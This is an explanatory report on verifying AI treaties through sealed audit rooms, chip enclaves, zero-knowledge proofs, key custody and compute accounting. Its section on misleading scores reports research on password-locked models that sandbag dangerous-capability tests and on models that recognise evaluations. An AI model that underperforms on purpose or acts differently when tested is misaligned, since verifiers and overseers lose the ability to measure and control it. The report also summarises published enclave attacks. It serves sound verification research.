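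Companies usually want their models to score high on tests, and a model scores higher if the test questions leak into its training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. Under a capability limit, the developer wants a low score, which is much easier to fake than a high one.

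### One test from start to finish

Suppose the two states run the test in a sealed audit environment.

1. State A has already committed to its weights. The Verifier now commits to its exercises and its scoring program, so neither side can adjust its material after learning about the other's. Salted commitments reveal nothing useful at this stage.
2. A loads the weights and the software that runs them. The computers recompute the commitment and check that it is in the declared inventory, which stops A from substituting a weaker model. Any equipment that the Verifier brought could secretly copy the weights.
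3. The Verifier loads the exercises. A's software could save a copy of them or hide them in whatever data leaves the room.
4. The model attempts the exercises and the scoring program marks its answers. A might learn roughly how long the answers are from the electricity that the computers use. The Verifier could slip in a question that has nothing to do with cyberattacks, such as what the model knows about A's missiles.
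5. The computers release the agreed result. A dishonest scoring program could hide part of the answer about missiles in the score. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, enough to carry almost ten bits of information, whereas "pass" or "fail" carries only one.
6. Guards cut the power, wipe the memory and destroy the drives. If they miss something, whoever keeps the equipment may recover the other side's secrets.

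Each side would want to read the other's software before running it, but the software may be secret too. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party redact parts of its code, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list might include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. This should stop hidden code from sending data out directly. A scoring program could still encode a secret in the score, so rival states would be wise to release only a pass or a fail.

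Repeated tests can reveal A's score even if each test reveals only a single bit. If the Verifier could choose a new limit for each test, it could halve the range of possible scores every time and find the score to the nearest percentage point in about seven tests. The treaty should therefore fix the limit and restrict retests.

Secret exercises also give A a reason to doubt a bad result, because the Verifier could write trivially easy ones and then announce that A's model was dangerous. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out that a score on a private benchmark means nothing by itself. The parties could agree on how to write the exercises and let a neutral body draw them at random from a large pool. The Verifier could also open its commitment to the exercises a few years later, once they were out of date.

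The number of exercises also matters. If the model completes 17% of 300 exercises, chance could account for the gap between that score and the 20% limit, because the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range is about 21%. With the same score on 1,000 exercises, the upper end falls to 19%.

### Sealed rooms, enclaves and proofs

A sealed room gives the Verifier the most freedom. It could hold as many chips as the model needs, and the Verifier could fine-tune the model or give it tools. Enough chips for the 500-billion-weight model from earlier examples cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so guards and construction might well cost more than the chips. Nobody seems to have built such a room for AI, and Baker and colleagues write that states still need, among other things, small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

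The parties could instead use an enclave, a protected part of a chip that encrypts everything in its memory and attests to the software it is running. Each side checks the attestation, then sends its secrets to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The chip creates a new memory key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. This does most of the erasing, because data left in the enclave's memory can't be read without the key.

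*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. An enclave runs the tests and releases a single combined result, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. Later, another enclave can load the model, check its hash against that statement, and sign each of the model's answers to users. A treaty could use these signatures to check that answers given in everyday use came from the tested model.

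The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics chip without an enclave processed 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000. The prototype cost about 48 times as much mostly because it ran the model on a general-purpose processor; the enclave itself raised the cost by a factor of about 2.2. If each of the 1,000 cyberattack exercises took 10,000 tokens, the whole test would take about 63 days and cost $580 on the prototype, compared with 14 hours and $12 on the graphics chip.

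The prototype also had too little memory for the full model, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed it to 4 bits per weight. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU exam, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the graphics chip (which also had room for longer texts). Under a treaty limit of 55%, the compressed copy would have passed even though the original exceeded the limit. An enclave can prove that it compressed the declared model correctly, but for a capability limit the Verifier should insist on testing the version that the state runs.

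Enclaves on graphics chips avoid most of this overhead. Trask and colleagues used one for what they believe was the first test to keep both a leading company's weights and another organisation's questions secret. Google loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on an H100 chip in its own cloud. The auditing institute AVERI supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards from a reserve set that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, but they took this figure from Nvidia and didn't measure it in the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than the overhead.

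Two rival states would have to change much of that arrangement. Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and checked the enclave's attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because replacing Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering, but it agreed to go ahead. AVERI's staff also read and judged the individual answers, which a state might not let its rival do.

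In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that secure testing was "nearly solved in theory" for basic evaluations, but that existing hardware might not be secure enough for use between states. The pilot supports the first claim but can't settle the second, because neither party was an intelligence agency trying to break the enclave. It also doesn't show that the method works for the largest models. In 2024, Nvidia's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time, and Trask and colleagues list large clusters as their next step.

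Zero-knowledge proofs need no trusted chip. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the Prover shows that the committed weights produce a certain score on a given set of questions, and compares that score with a threshold. A further proof can combine the results for all the questions, so that the Verifier learns only the total.

South and colleagues tried this on small models in 2024. They took 2,781 seconds to prove one step of a language model with 250,000 weights, and the Prover needed a 219-gigabyte file. Solberg's system, Sable, now handles a model 128,000 times larger at about 0.02 seconds per token. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving the answers to all 1,000 exercises would cost about $156, or roughly $2,400 for a model with 500 billion weights. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. Liang and colleagues'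 system does, and they estimate that it would take 130.6 seconds to prove a 13-billion-weight model's result on 512 tokens of text, based on adding up the times for separate operations.

The bigger drawback is that the Prover has to see the exercises to compute the proof. If A has already committed to its weights, it can't change the model after reading the exercises, so the result is still valid. But the Verifier can't reuse them, because A can train its next model to fail them. For 52 versions a year, the Verifier would have to write 52,000 exercises. Some of the best exercises about weapons might also be too secret or too dangerous to show a rival. Tests in which the model writes and runs programs are harder still, since the proof would have to cover those programs as well.

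| | Sealed room | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the questions stay hidden from the Prover? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the parties must trust | Their own computers and guards | The chip maker, the cloud operator and the approved software | The proof system and its software |
| Fine-tuning and tools during the test | Yes | Only with code that both sides approve | Not yet practical |
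| Cost | No measurements | 2.2 times an ordinary processor in the 2025 prototype, and under 5% extra on an H100 according to Nvidia | About $156 for 10 million tokens with 32 billion weights |
| Status | Design | Pilot with a commercial model | Prototypes |

The sealed room seems the best choice for states, mainly because the Verifier can do more there than query the model. Until someone builds one, human inspectors could watch the developer's staff run the tests, although Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with enough access to be sure of the model would be a security risk.

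### What nuclear inspectors measure

Nuclear scientists have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector needs to check whether a sealed container holds a real warhead, but a warhead's radiation reveals secrets about its design. A device called an information barrier solves this by measuring the radiation, comparing it with agreed thresholds and showing only a green or red light. CIVET, the American system mentioned earlier, works this way.

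From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device for inspecting plutonium from weapons. An information barrier would hide the measurements and show only the result. The device would show a green light if plutonium was present, its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons, and its mass was above an agreed minimum. The owner needed to be sure that the device leaked nothing else, and the inspector needed to be sure that the green light wasn't rigged. In an AI test, the model's owner and the inspector would need the same assurances.

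Testing an AI model is harder than confirming a warhead by its radiation, because the model's owner wants to show that an ability is absent and can do that by hiding it. A warhead's owner wants to show that something is there, so it gains nothing by weakening the radiation. A model can also respond to a test differently from an ordinary request, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it.

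### Why a genuine score can mislead

A limit on capability has to apply to the best result that anyone could get from the model. Write S(W, e) for the score of weights *W* when someone uses method *e*, which includes the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and any fine-tuning. The capability that a treaty needs to limit is

C(W) = max<sub>e</sub> S(W, e),

the highest score over all possible methods. The Verifier can try only some of them. If one of them gives a score above 20%, then the model is over the limit. If they all give scores below 20%, the model might still be over it.

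The gap between a model's test score and what users can achieve with it can be large even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model completes a particular exercise in 5% of attempts. A hacker who can see whether an attack worked can keep trying, and has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A test that allows one attempt at each such exercise would record an expected score of 5%. Better tools can also widen the gap, so the Verifier should test the model with the software listed in the state's inventory as well as with its own. Users may also discover better methods years after the model has passed.

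A state can also train a model to underperform on tests. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. The models' scores on other subjects stayed largely intact. A commitment to the weights does not help against this, because the tested model and the declared model are the same file, and the state can add the password when it wants the real answers.

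Fine-tuning is the best available countermeasure. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in the same year that training a password-locked model on a few good answers often restored the hidden ability. This is a strong reason to let the Verifier fine-tune models in a sealed room. However, they had locked the models with ordinary training, and a state would have every reason to look for a lock that fine-tuning couldn't easily undo.

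The Verifier could also test checkpoints at regular intervals during training, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests. If a model completed 30% of the exercises in March and 15% in June, the state would have to explain the drop. It might have complied with the treaty by removing the capability, or it might only have hidden the capability.

A model that can recognise a test might underperform on it without its developer's knowledge. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The model could therefore often recognise a test, though the study doesn't show that it would lower its score in one. A test would probably be even easier to recognise in a sealed room with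 no internet connection and a long series of cyberattack exercises. The Verifier could mix the exercises with recorded requests from real users, which would at least make them less conspicuous.

Scher and Thiergart would like developers to prove that a test has brought out a model's full ability, but they think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in its *Summary*, a 2026 guide to their report, that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Krywko reports the same problem among commercial auditors in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). MIRI thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI development, so tests could become more useful once a treaty was in force.

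### Limiting training instead

A treaty can avoid many of these problems by limiting the computation used in training, as the draft treaty's Article IV does. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take at least 386 H100s running for a month, and inspectors can count chips. The Verifier needs no secret test questions, and nothing a model does during a test can change how much computation was used to train it. The limit also applies before the model exists, whereas a capability test can only find a dangerous model after someone has trained it.

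Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a state might declare a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Scher and Thiergart warn that the difference could confuse a Verifier trying to match declared work to the number of chips. A state might also claim that it repeated calculations to hide extra training.

The main weakness is that computation is only what MIRI calls a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a training run just under the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would produce a model that would have needed nearly 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would require them to monitor smaller groups of chips. A small model distilled from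 a powerful one could also stay well under the limit. Some models also get better results when they use more computation on each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Capability tests measure what the treaty aims to limit, but a state can manipulate them much more easily than measurements of training computation. It seems sensible, then, to make the training limit the main rule and test the models that fall below it. A model that fails a fair test is over the capability limit however little computation its training used, so the Verifier could ban it and ask for its training transcript. A pass should count for less. Baker and colleagues caution that even when a Verifier can confirm that a model scored below a set level, someone still has to work out whether staying below that level prevents the harm.

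If a state's declared models test within the limits, intelligence agencies could look for signs that the state is using more capable AI. For example, if the declared models all fail at programming while the state's companies are replacing most of their programmers with AI, then either the models are more capable than the tests showed or the state is running a model it hasn't declared. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of evidence to be weakest for cyberattacks and AI research, because a state can use AI for both without outsiders noticing.

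## Who holds the keys and who makes the trusted hardware

When an enclave signs a test result, or a chip signs the hash of a weight snapshot, the Verifier relies on a secret key inside the hardware. Anyone with a copy of that key can sign false results that look genuine. The parties to a treaty would therefore have to agree on who makes the chips, who creates their keys and who can change their software. Today one private company usually controls all three, and for most advanced AI chips that company is American.

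### From a burned-in key to a signed report

Nvidia's recent AI chips show how one signature comes to depend on another:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private signing key into each chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can read it.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key, so that others can tell that the key belongs to a real Nvidia chip.
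3. When the chip starts, a root of trust built into it checks the firmware's signature. The chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that nobody can alter the firmware between loading and the next reset.
4. The chip signs a report on its own state, and the server's main processor supplies a similar one. Nvidia's online service compares both with a list of reference values.
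5. A program in the enclave hashes the model it loads and puts the hash in a signed statement, as in the *Attestable Audits* prototype.

Nvidia's check typically happens once, at start-up, so a Verifier who wants to know which model the chip held later has to rely on the program in step 5.

| Link | Who could forge it | What the forger would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Anyone who extracts it, or a maker that kept a copy | False reports in the name of one real chip |
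| Maker's certificate | The maker, or a government that controls the maker | Valid reports from any number of imaginary chips |
| Signed firmware | The maker, its government, or a thief with the firmware-signing key | Real chips that leave a forbidden model out of their logs |
| Reference values | Whoever runs the checking service | Approval for altered firmware |
| Report of the loaded model | Whoever can alter the program that hashes the model | A declared model's hash on a forbidden model |

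If the maker had ever signed firmware without logging, the owner could reinstall that version without forging anything, so Shavit wants chips to reject older firmware. An owner could also delay installing the logging version until just before an inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to report at an earlier date that it had the update.

### Why a maker's signature is worth less between states

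A company that rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider can reasonably assume that Nvidia won't help the provider cheat, but states inspecting each other's data centres can't assume the same of a chipmaker. If the United States and China both used Nvidia chips, Chinese inspectors in Virginia would have to consider that Washington might compel Nvidia to sign firmware that hides a forbidden model. American inspectors in Guizhou would have less reason to worry about Nvidia, but the Chinese operator could spend years taking the chips apart. If China used chips from its own companies instead, the Americans would have to worry about both the maker and the operator.

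A dishonest designer could hide a backdoor in a chip, and Baker and colleagues point out that it could also misstate the chip's performance. If the designer understated the chip's speed, a Verifier who compared declared work with the chip's stated capacity would overlook the time left for undeclared work. The Verifier could catch a large lie by comparing the new chip with a familiar one.

Honest manufacturers can also ship flawed hardware. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD enclaves and roots of trust. Manufacturers can fix some flaws in firmware, but flaws in the hardware are usually permanent. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

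### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Shavit wrote in 2023 that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. Researchers have since shown that this can be done cheaply.

| Attack | Hardware | What researchers showed | Cost of equipment | Makers' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to data in enclaves | Under €50 | Out of scope |
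| WireTap (2025) | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | A break of Intel's SGX enclaves | Under about $1,000 | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Recent Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Theft of attestation keys, which also defeated Nvidia's attestation | Under $1,000 | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (2026) | Some AMD Zen 5 processors | Access to protected memory and forged reports, using software alone | None | Fixes |
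| AMD firmware flaw (2026) | Several generations of AMD's EPYC | Possible control of AMD's security processor | Not published | Fixes, although out of scope |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a single cost range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM. TEE.fail is the most important of these attacks for a treaty. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers could use the stolen keys to run AI workloads with no enclave protection and still pass Nvidia's checks. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system, which a state that owns the server already has.

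Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it doesn't design its enclaves to resist physical attacks of this type. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix, as it does in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a team that included KU Leuven researchers. This position is defensible when buyers mainly fear hackers and curious administrators, since cloud companies guard their buildings, but under a treaty the building belongs to the Prover, the party that might attack the hardware.

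AMD issued fixes for both 2026 discoveries. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the Fabricked attack worked every time without physical access, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers the other flaw, which AMD fixed even though exploiting it requires physical access. AMD issued the first of these fixes nine months before it disclosed the flaw in August. During those months, a Verifier would have accepted reports from processors that AMD knew were vulnerable.

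### Open designs and inspections

One remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust so that a suspicious state can search it for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design, and the Open Compute Project, an industry group, has another called Caliptra. Shavit reported in 2023 that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra.

The Verifier would still have to trust that the factory built the published design and that the rest of the chip depends on that design. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy that is on the chip but does not control it. Most of the surrounding system would also remain secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's enclaves, calls them proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

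Inspectors could check the hardware. Shavit expected most physical attacks to damage a chip in ways its owner could hardly hide, especially if the chip had tamper-evident packaging. The Battering RAM attack weakens this argument, because KU Leuven says an attacker can carry it out without leaving a trace. Seals and cameras would therefore have to protect the whole server from the day it arrived.

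Inspectors could look for backdoors added at the factory by stripping sample chips layer by layer and scanning them with an electron microscope. If 1% of a state's chips had an illicit change, inspectors would need to destroy about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would cost $9 million if the chips were H100s. They would also need to compare the scans with a design known to be free of backdoors, since a backdoor in the official design would appear in every chip.

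Experts disagree about how much such scans would find. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. A reader of his draft replied that tests of the chip's random numbers would detect that sabotage. Baker and colleagues cite work suggesting that careful scans of selected areas could find even subtle changes. But Cankaya reports that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

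### Devices that check each other

The two sides could instead each build a device for the same job, such as hashing the traffic on a cable, and accept a hash only when both devices produce it. If State A's device gave a false hash, State B's device would give a different one. Neither state would have to understand the other's chip. This works well for hashes because the same data always has the same correct hash.

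Both devices must receive the same data and must not share a flawed component that an attacker could exploit in both. The parties also need a way to handle disagreements. Cankaya lists the alarm as an open problem, since a state that can tamper with a device might also be able to silence its alarm.

Another difficulty is that B's device would sit inside A's data centre and read A's secrets. Cankaya's 2026 proposal addresses this by extending the principle to the whole system, so that neither state relies on a chip the other made. The only parts both states must trust are ones without chips, such as glass splitters, one-way optical links and shielded enclosures. Inspectors can examine a splitter under a microscope, or swap it out at short notice and take it to a laboratory.

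B's device sends a hash out of the building as light. A's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on at a time that B's device can't control. This removes any message hidden in the light or its timing. A splitter returns a copy to B's device, which checks that A hasn't changed the hash.

The computers that each side has to trust can be small, because they mostly compare results and control what data leaves. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a separate device checks a processor's work before releasing any output. The device is described in 3,543 lines of hardware code, compared with millions of lines of software in the Linux operating system.

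Cankaya's proposal assumes that each state can obtain simple chips it trusts, and that guards can keep both sides from tampering with the equipment. It also assumes that the computers in the audit environment, including the third party's, share no weakness. A rival could build a replica of the system and practise attacks on it in secret. Cankaya hasn't settled how to install the devices safely or supply them with power.

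Even so, a guarded building seems a better basis for an agreement between rivals than the attestation keys in AI chips. Guarding one is expensive, but states know how to do it, whereas they don't know how to prove that a rival's processor has no backdoor. Attestation could still serve as an extra check, since a cheater would have to defeat it as well.

### Who should hold which key

A treaty would involve at least four kinds of secret: the device keys in chips, the keys makers use to sign firmware, the keys states use to sign their declarations, and the random numbers that open states' commitments. A state could hold a secret alone, give it to an international body, or split it so that several holders must act together to use it.

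A secret can be split with simple algebra. To split the number 37 among three holders, choose a random slope, say 20, and draw the line

f(x) = 37 + 20x.

The holders receive f(1) = 57, f(2) = 77 and f(3) = 97. Any two can draw the line through their points and find the key, f(0) = 37. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any slope. Real systems use very large numbers that wrap around at a prime. With a curve of higher degree, more holders must combine their points. Related methods let the holders sign a message together without assembling the key in one place.

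| Secret | Held by the state | Held by an international body | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device keys | The state could forge its own logs | One leak could expose every chip | Better to keep each key in its chip and have several parties certify it |
| Firmware-signing keys | The state could approve firmware that skips logging | Hackers who broke into the body could alter every chip | Neither state could change the firmware alone, but either could block a fix |
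| Declaration key | Only the state can sign, as it should be | The body could forge declarations, and the state could disown real ones | Useful inside a government, so that no single official can sign |
| Opening secrets | The state could lose them, or pretend to | The body could open entries without permission | Protects against accidents, but the number of holders required decides who can open an entry |

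The number of signatures required for firmware matters because, if the two states and an international body each held a share of the signing key and any two could sign, one state and the body could install software on the other state's chips. Rival states would probably insist that both sign. Either could then delay an urgent security fix, so the treaty would need a deadline for objections and a rule for what chips may do while the fix is pending. Existing chips would be hard to convert because they accept any firmware their maker signs, and the code that checks the signature often can't be changed.

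A state should keep its own declaration key and opening secrets, split into shares held by several of its institutions. If outsiders held enough shares to open the state's commitments, they could read the entries that the commitments are meant to hide. None of these arrangements appears to exist for AI chips, and the main verification proposals contain little about custody.

### A lost opening secret

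Suppose State A commits to a checkpoint in March, and a fire in October destroys the random number A used for the commitment. In November the Verifier asks A to open the entry. A still has the weights, but it can't recompute the commitment without the 256-bit number, which is impossible to guess.

If the treaty extended Cankaya's strict rule on missing traffic to commitments, A would fail the challenge. A could limit the damage by bringing the weights into the sealed audit environment and matching them with snapshots in its chips' logs, since Shavit's design hashes those snapshots without a secret number. This would show which model ran, but not that A had declared it in March. A would have to declare the model again under a new date, and the parties might agree beforehand on how many such losses to tolerate.

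Backups would take little storage. A million checkpoints with five salted fields each need five million random numbers, or 160 megabytes at 32 bytes apiece. If A derived them all from one master key, as in the Warhead Passport, it would need to back up only 32 bytes, but it could not open any entry if it lost the key.

Say A splits the master key into five shares, any three of which can restore it, and has a 1% chance of losing each share in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing three or more is about one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single copy. A thief would need to steal three shares, but a government that wanted to lose the key could still order all five destroyed.

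### A stolen device key

In November 2025, Intel revoked a genuine Intel key that had been stolen and that the TEE.fail researchers' bot used to produce fake attestations. Intel asked everyone who checks attestations to download the revocation list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. Checkers using an older list, including the sample tool supplied with the bot, would continue to accept the fakes.

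Intel knew about the theft because the researchers had announced it. Under a treaty, the most likely thief is the chip's owner, who would keep the theft secret. The owner could run a forbidden model on the chip while another computer used the stolen key to sign logs for a permitted one. The Verifier might notice if reports signed with one key came from two places at once or covered more work than one chip could do, but a careful cheat would avoid both.

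If the Verifier discovered that a chip's signing key had been stolen, the safe choice would be to doubt every report the chip had signed since its last physical inspection. In Shavit's example, inspectors check 771 of 100,000 chips a year, so an average chip would wait about 130 years between inspections. Most chips would never be inspected, and if the key to one of them were stolen, the Verifier would have to doubt every report it had signed.

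A stolen chip key compromises only one chip, and the training run in Shavit's example would need 314. A stolen firmware-signing key is much worse, because an attacker could use it to change the software on every chip of that model. A break in the signature method would be worse still. Intel's attestations use 256-bit elliptic curves, and Valsorda suspects that the weaknesses announced in December 2026 include one in these curves. If he is right, an attacker might be able to forge reports without touching a chip.

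The power to revoke keys also needs limits. An American company that revoked the keys of Chinese data centres could make honest operators look like cheats. The parties could let either side suspend a key for a few days, but require an inspection and both sides' approval before a key is permanently revoked.

### A state that leaves

If State A withdraws after three years, it still has its chips, its models and its opening secrets. The Verifier keeps A's signed declarations, the logs it has received and the results of past audits. A can't alter its old commitments, but nobody can make it open any it hasn't already opened.

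If state A leaves the treaty, what happens to its chips depends on who controls their firmware. If A's own companies make the chips, A can order new firmware that doesn't log. If both states have to sign updates, A can't lawfully update its chips on its own, even to fix a security flaw, unless the treaty releases the key when a state leaves. A might then try to break the chips' protections, and it would no longer have to hide the attempt.

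Baker and colleagues discuss a stronger arrangement, offline licensing, under which chips slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence. If the Verifier issued the licences, A's chips would become much less useful soon after A withdrew. This would strongly deter withdrawal, but it would also let a rival cripple A's data centres during an unrelated crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder version in which a known set of A's own chips issues the licences and the Verifier only watches. A could then leave with its chips working, though the Verifier would see that it had stopped cooperating.

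The treaty should also state when A's declaration key expires, so that nobody can use it to sign a backdated declaration. If A later wanted to return, it could commit to every model it had trained while outside the treaty. But without independently dated logs, the Verifier would have little way to check A's account of those years.

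## What a declaration can show about undeclared models

Even if the keys are secure and the hardware has not been tampered with, a log covers only the chips that sign it, and a commitment to one model's weights provides no information about models the state left off its list.

Evidence that the list is complete has to come from the hardware. The argument has four premises:

1. The Verifier knows about every chip that could do a significant amount of forbidden work.
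2. It knows how much work those chips could have done in a given period.
3. It can match nearly all of that work to declared models.
4. The work left over is too little to break the rules.

If all four premises are true, the state lacked the computation for a forbidden model on any scale that matters, and the Verifier does not have to search for hidden files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the last step as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. In practice, every premise is somewhat uncertain, and small uncertainties leave a lot of computation unaccounted for.

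### How much work could go missing

Suppose a state declares a million H100-class chips and the Verifier can match 99% of their work to declared models. The other 1% is equivalent to 10,000 chips. An H100 can do about 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day at full speed. If the missing chips run at 40% of that for 90 days, they do

10,000 × 90 × 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

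The missing 1% comes to 900,000 chip-days, enough to train what was a leading model in 2024. According to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, or 885,000 chip-days. Frontier runs have grown since then. The United Nations brief reports that the computation they use has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about 30 times what the missing chip-days could supply.

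Whether a 1% gap matters depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals for AI agreements, four of which would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, one at 10<sup>25</sup> and two at 10<sup>27</sup>.

| Limit on a training run | Unaccounted chips that could reach it in 90 days | Share of a million chips |
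|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 322 | 0.03% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 3,215 | 0.3% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 321,500 | 32% |

With the highest limit, a Verifier could lose track of a quarter of the chips and still rule out a violation within 90 days. With the lowest, it would have to account for more than 99.96% of them.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Sixteen H100s can hold the 500-billion-weight model from earlier examples, so the missing 10,000 chips could run 625 copies. A single copy would use only 0.0016% of the state's million chips. Even at a tenth of the efficiency assumed above, that copy could produce about 55 million tokens a day, which is plenty for a small weapons team. No published method of accounting for a million chips is close to being accurate to 0.0016%.

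### What the six layers can see

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each intended to be able to verify compliance on its own, with the others as backup.

The first layer is security features inside the AI chips, which give the closest view because a chip can record the code and data it is running. But a state could run a forbidden job and delete the certificate the chip signed for it. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip also keep a count of its certificates in storage that nobody can roll back. If a chip has signed 812 certificates and the state hands over 811, the Verifier knows that one is missing. But a chip in a secret building would never report its count. Offline licensing would slow such a chip down, but to be sure that every chip had this feature, the Verifier would first have to find the factories and the older clusters by other means.

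Network taps, the second layer, are cheapest at the edge of a data centre. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts their upfront cost there at less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost. Taps inside would reveal more about secret work, but the links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, so the taps would have to keep only random samples. Links between individual chips are faster still, and engineers would have to redesign the hardware to tap them. Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to show from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared program.

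In the third layer, sensors measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and trusted computers check whether the declared jobs explain the readings. If a state says that its training software reaches 35% of the chips' top speed when it really reaches 40%, the declared job takes only seven-eighths of the declared time, and the state can use the rest for something else. On 100,000 chips, this is equivalent to having 12,500 secret ones. To catch this, the Verifier needs an independent estimate of how fast the job should run, and Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem. A measurement error of 1% could also hide the 10,000 chips in the example. One sensor per chip would be more precise than one per rack, but the parties would have to make and install millions of sensors.

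The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and meet the Verifier's staff regularly in person, and would reward them for reporting violations. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited with several well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, but with a team of 30 it would be only 26%. A state would choose those 30 for their loyalty and watch them closely, so the true figure could be much lower. Automation also makes a report less likely, because a project that uses AI to write its code needs fewer engineers.

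Interviews could catch people who don't intend to reveal anything. Inspectors would question staff separately, within an agreed scope, and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies, the last layer, can intercept messages, break into computers and recruit sources without the suspect state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of violations from these agencies. But a third country can't easily check what an agency reports, and the agency may withhold evidence to protect its source.

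Baker and colleagues don't estimate how long each layer would take to build, so the last column below draws partly on other work.

| Layer | What could defeat it | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | A dishonest maker, or an owner who breaks the protections | On sale, but not secure enough | One to four years for hardware that hashes weights, then time to replace old chips |
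| Network taps | Untapped links, or work that stays inside one machine | Common commercially, but treaty versions are only designs | Months for a demonstration at the edge, under two years for a device beside each chip |
| Sensors | Jobs too small to stand out from measurement error | Early tests on real chips | Probably years, since the analysis is unsolved |
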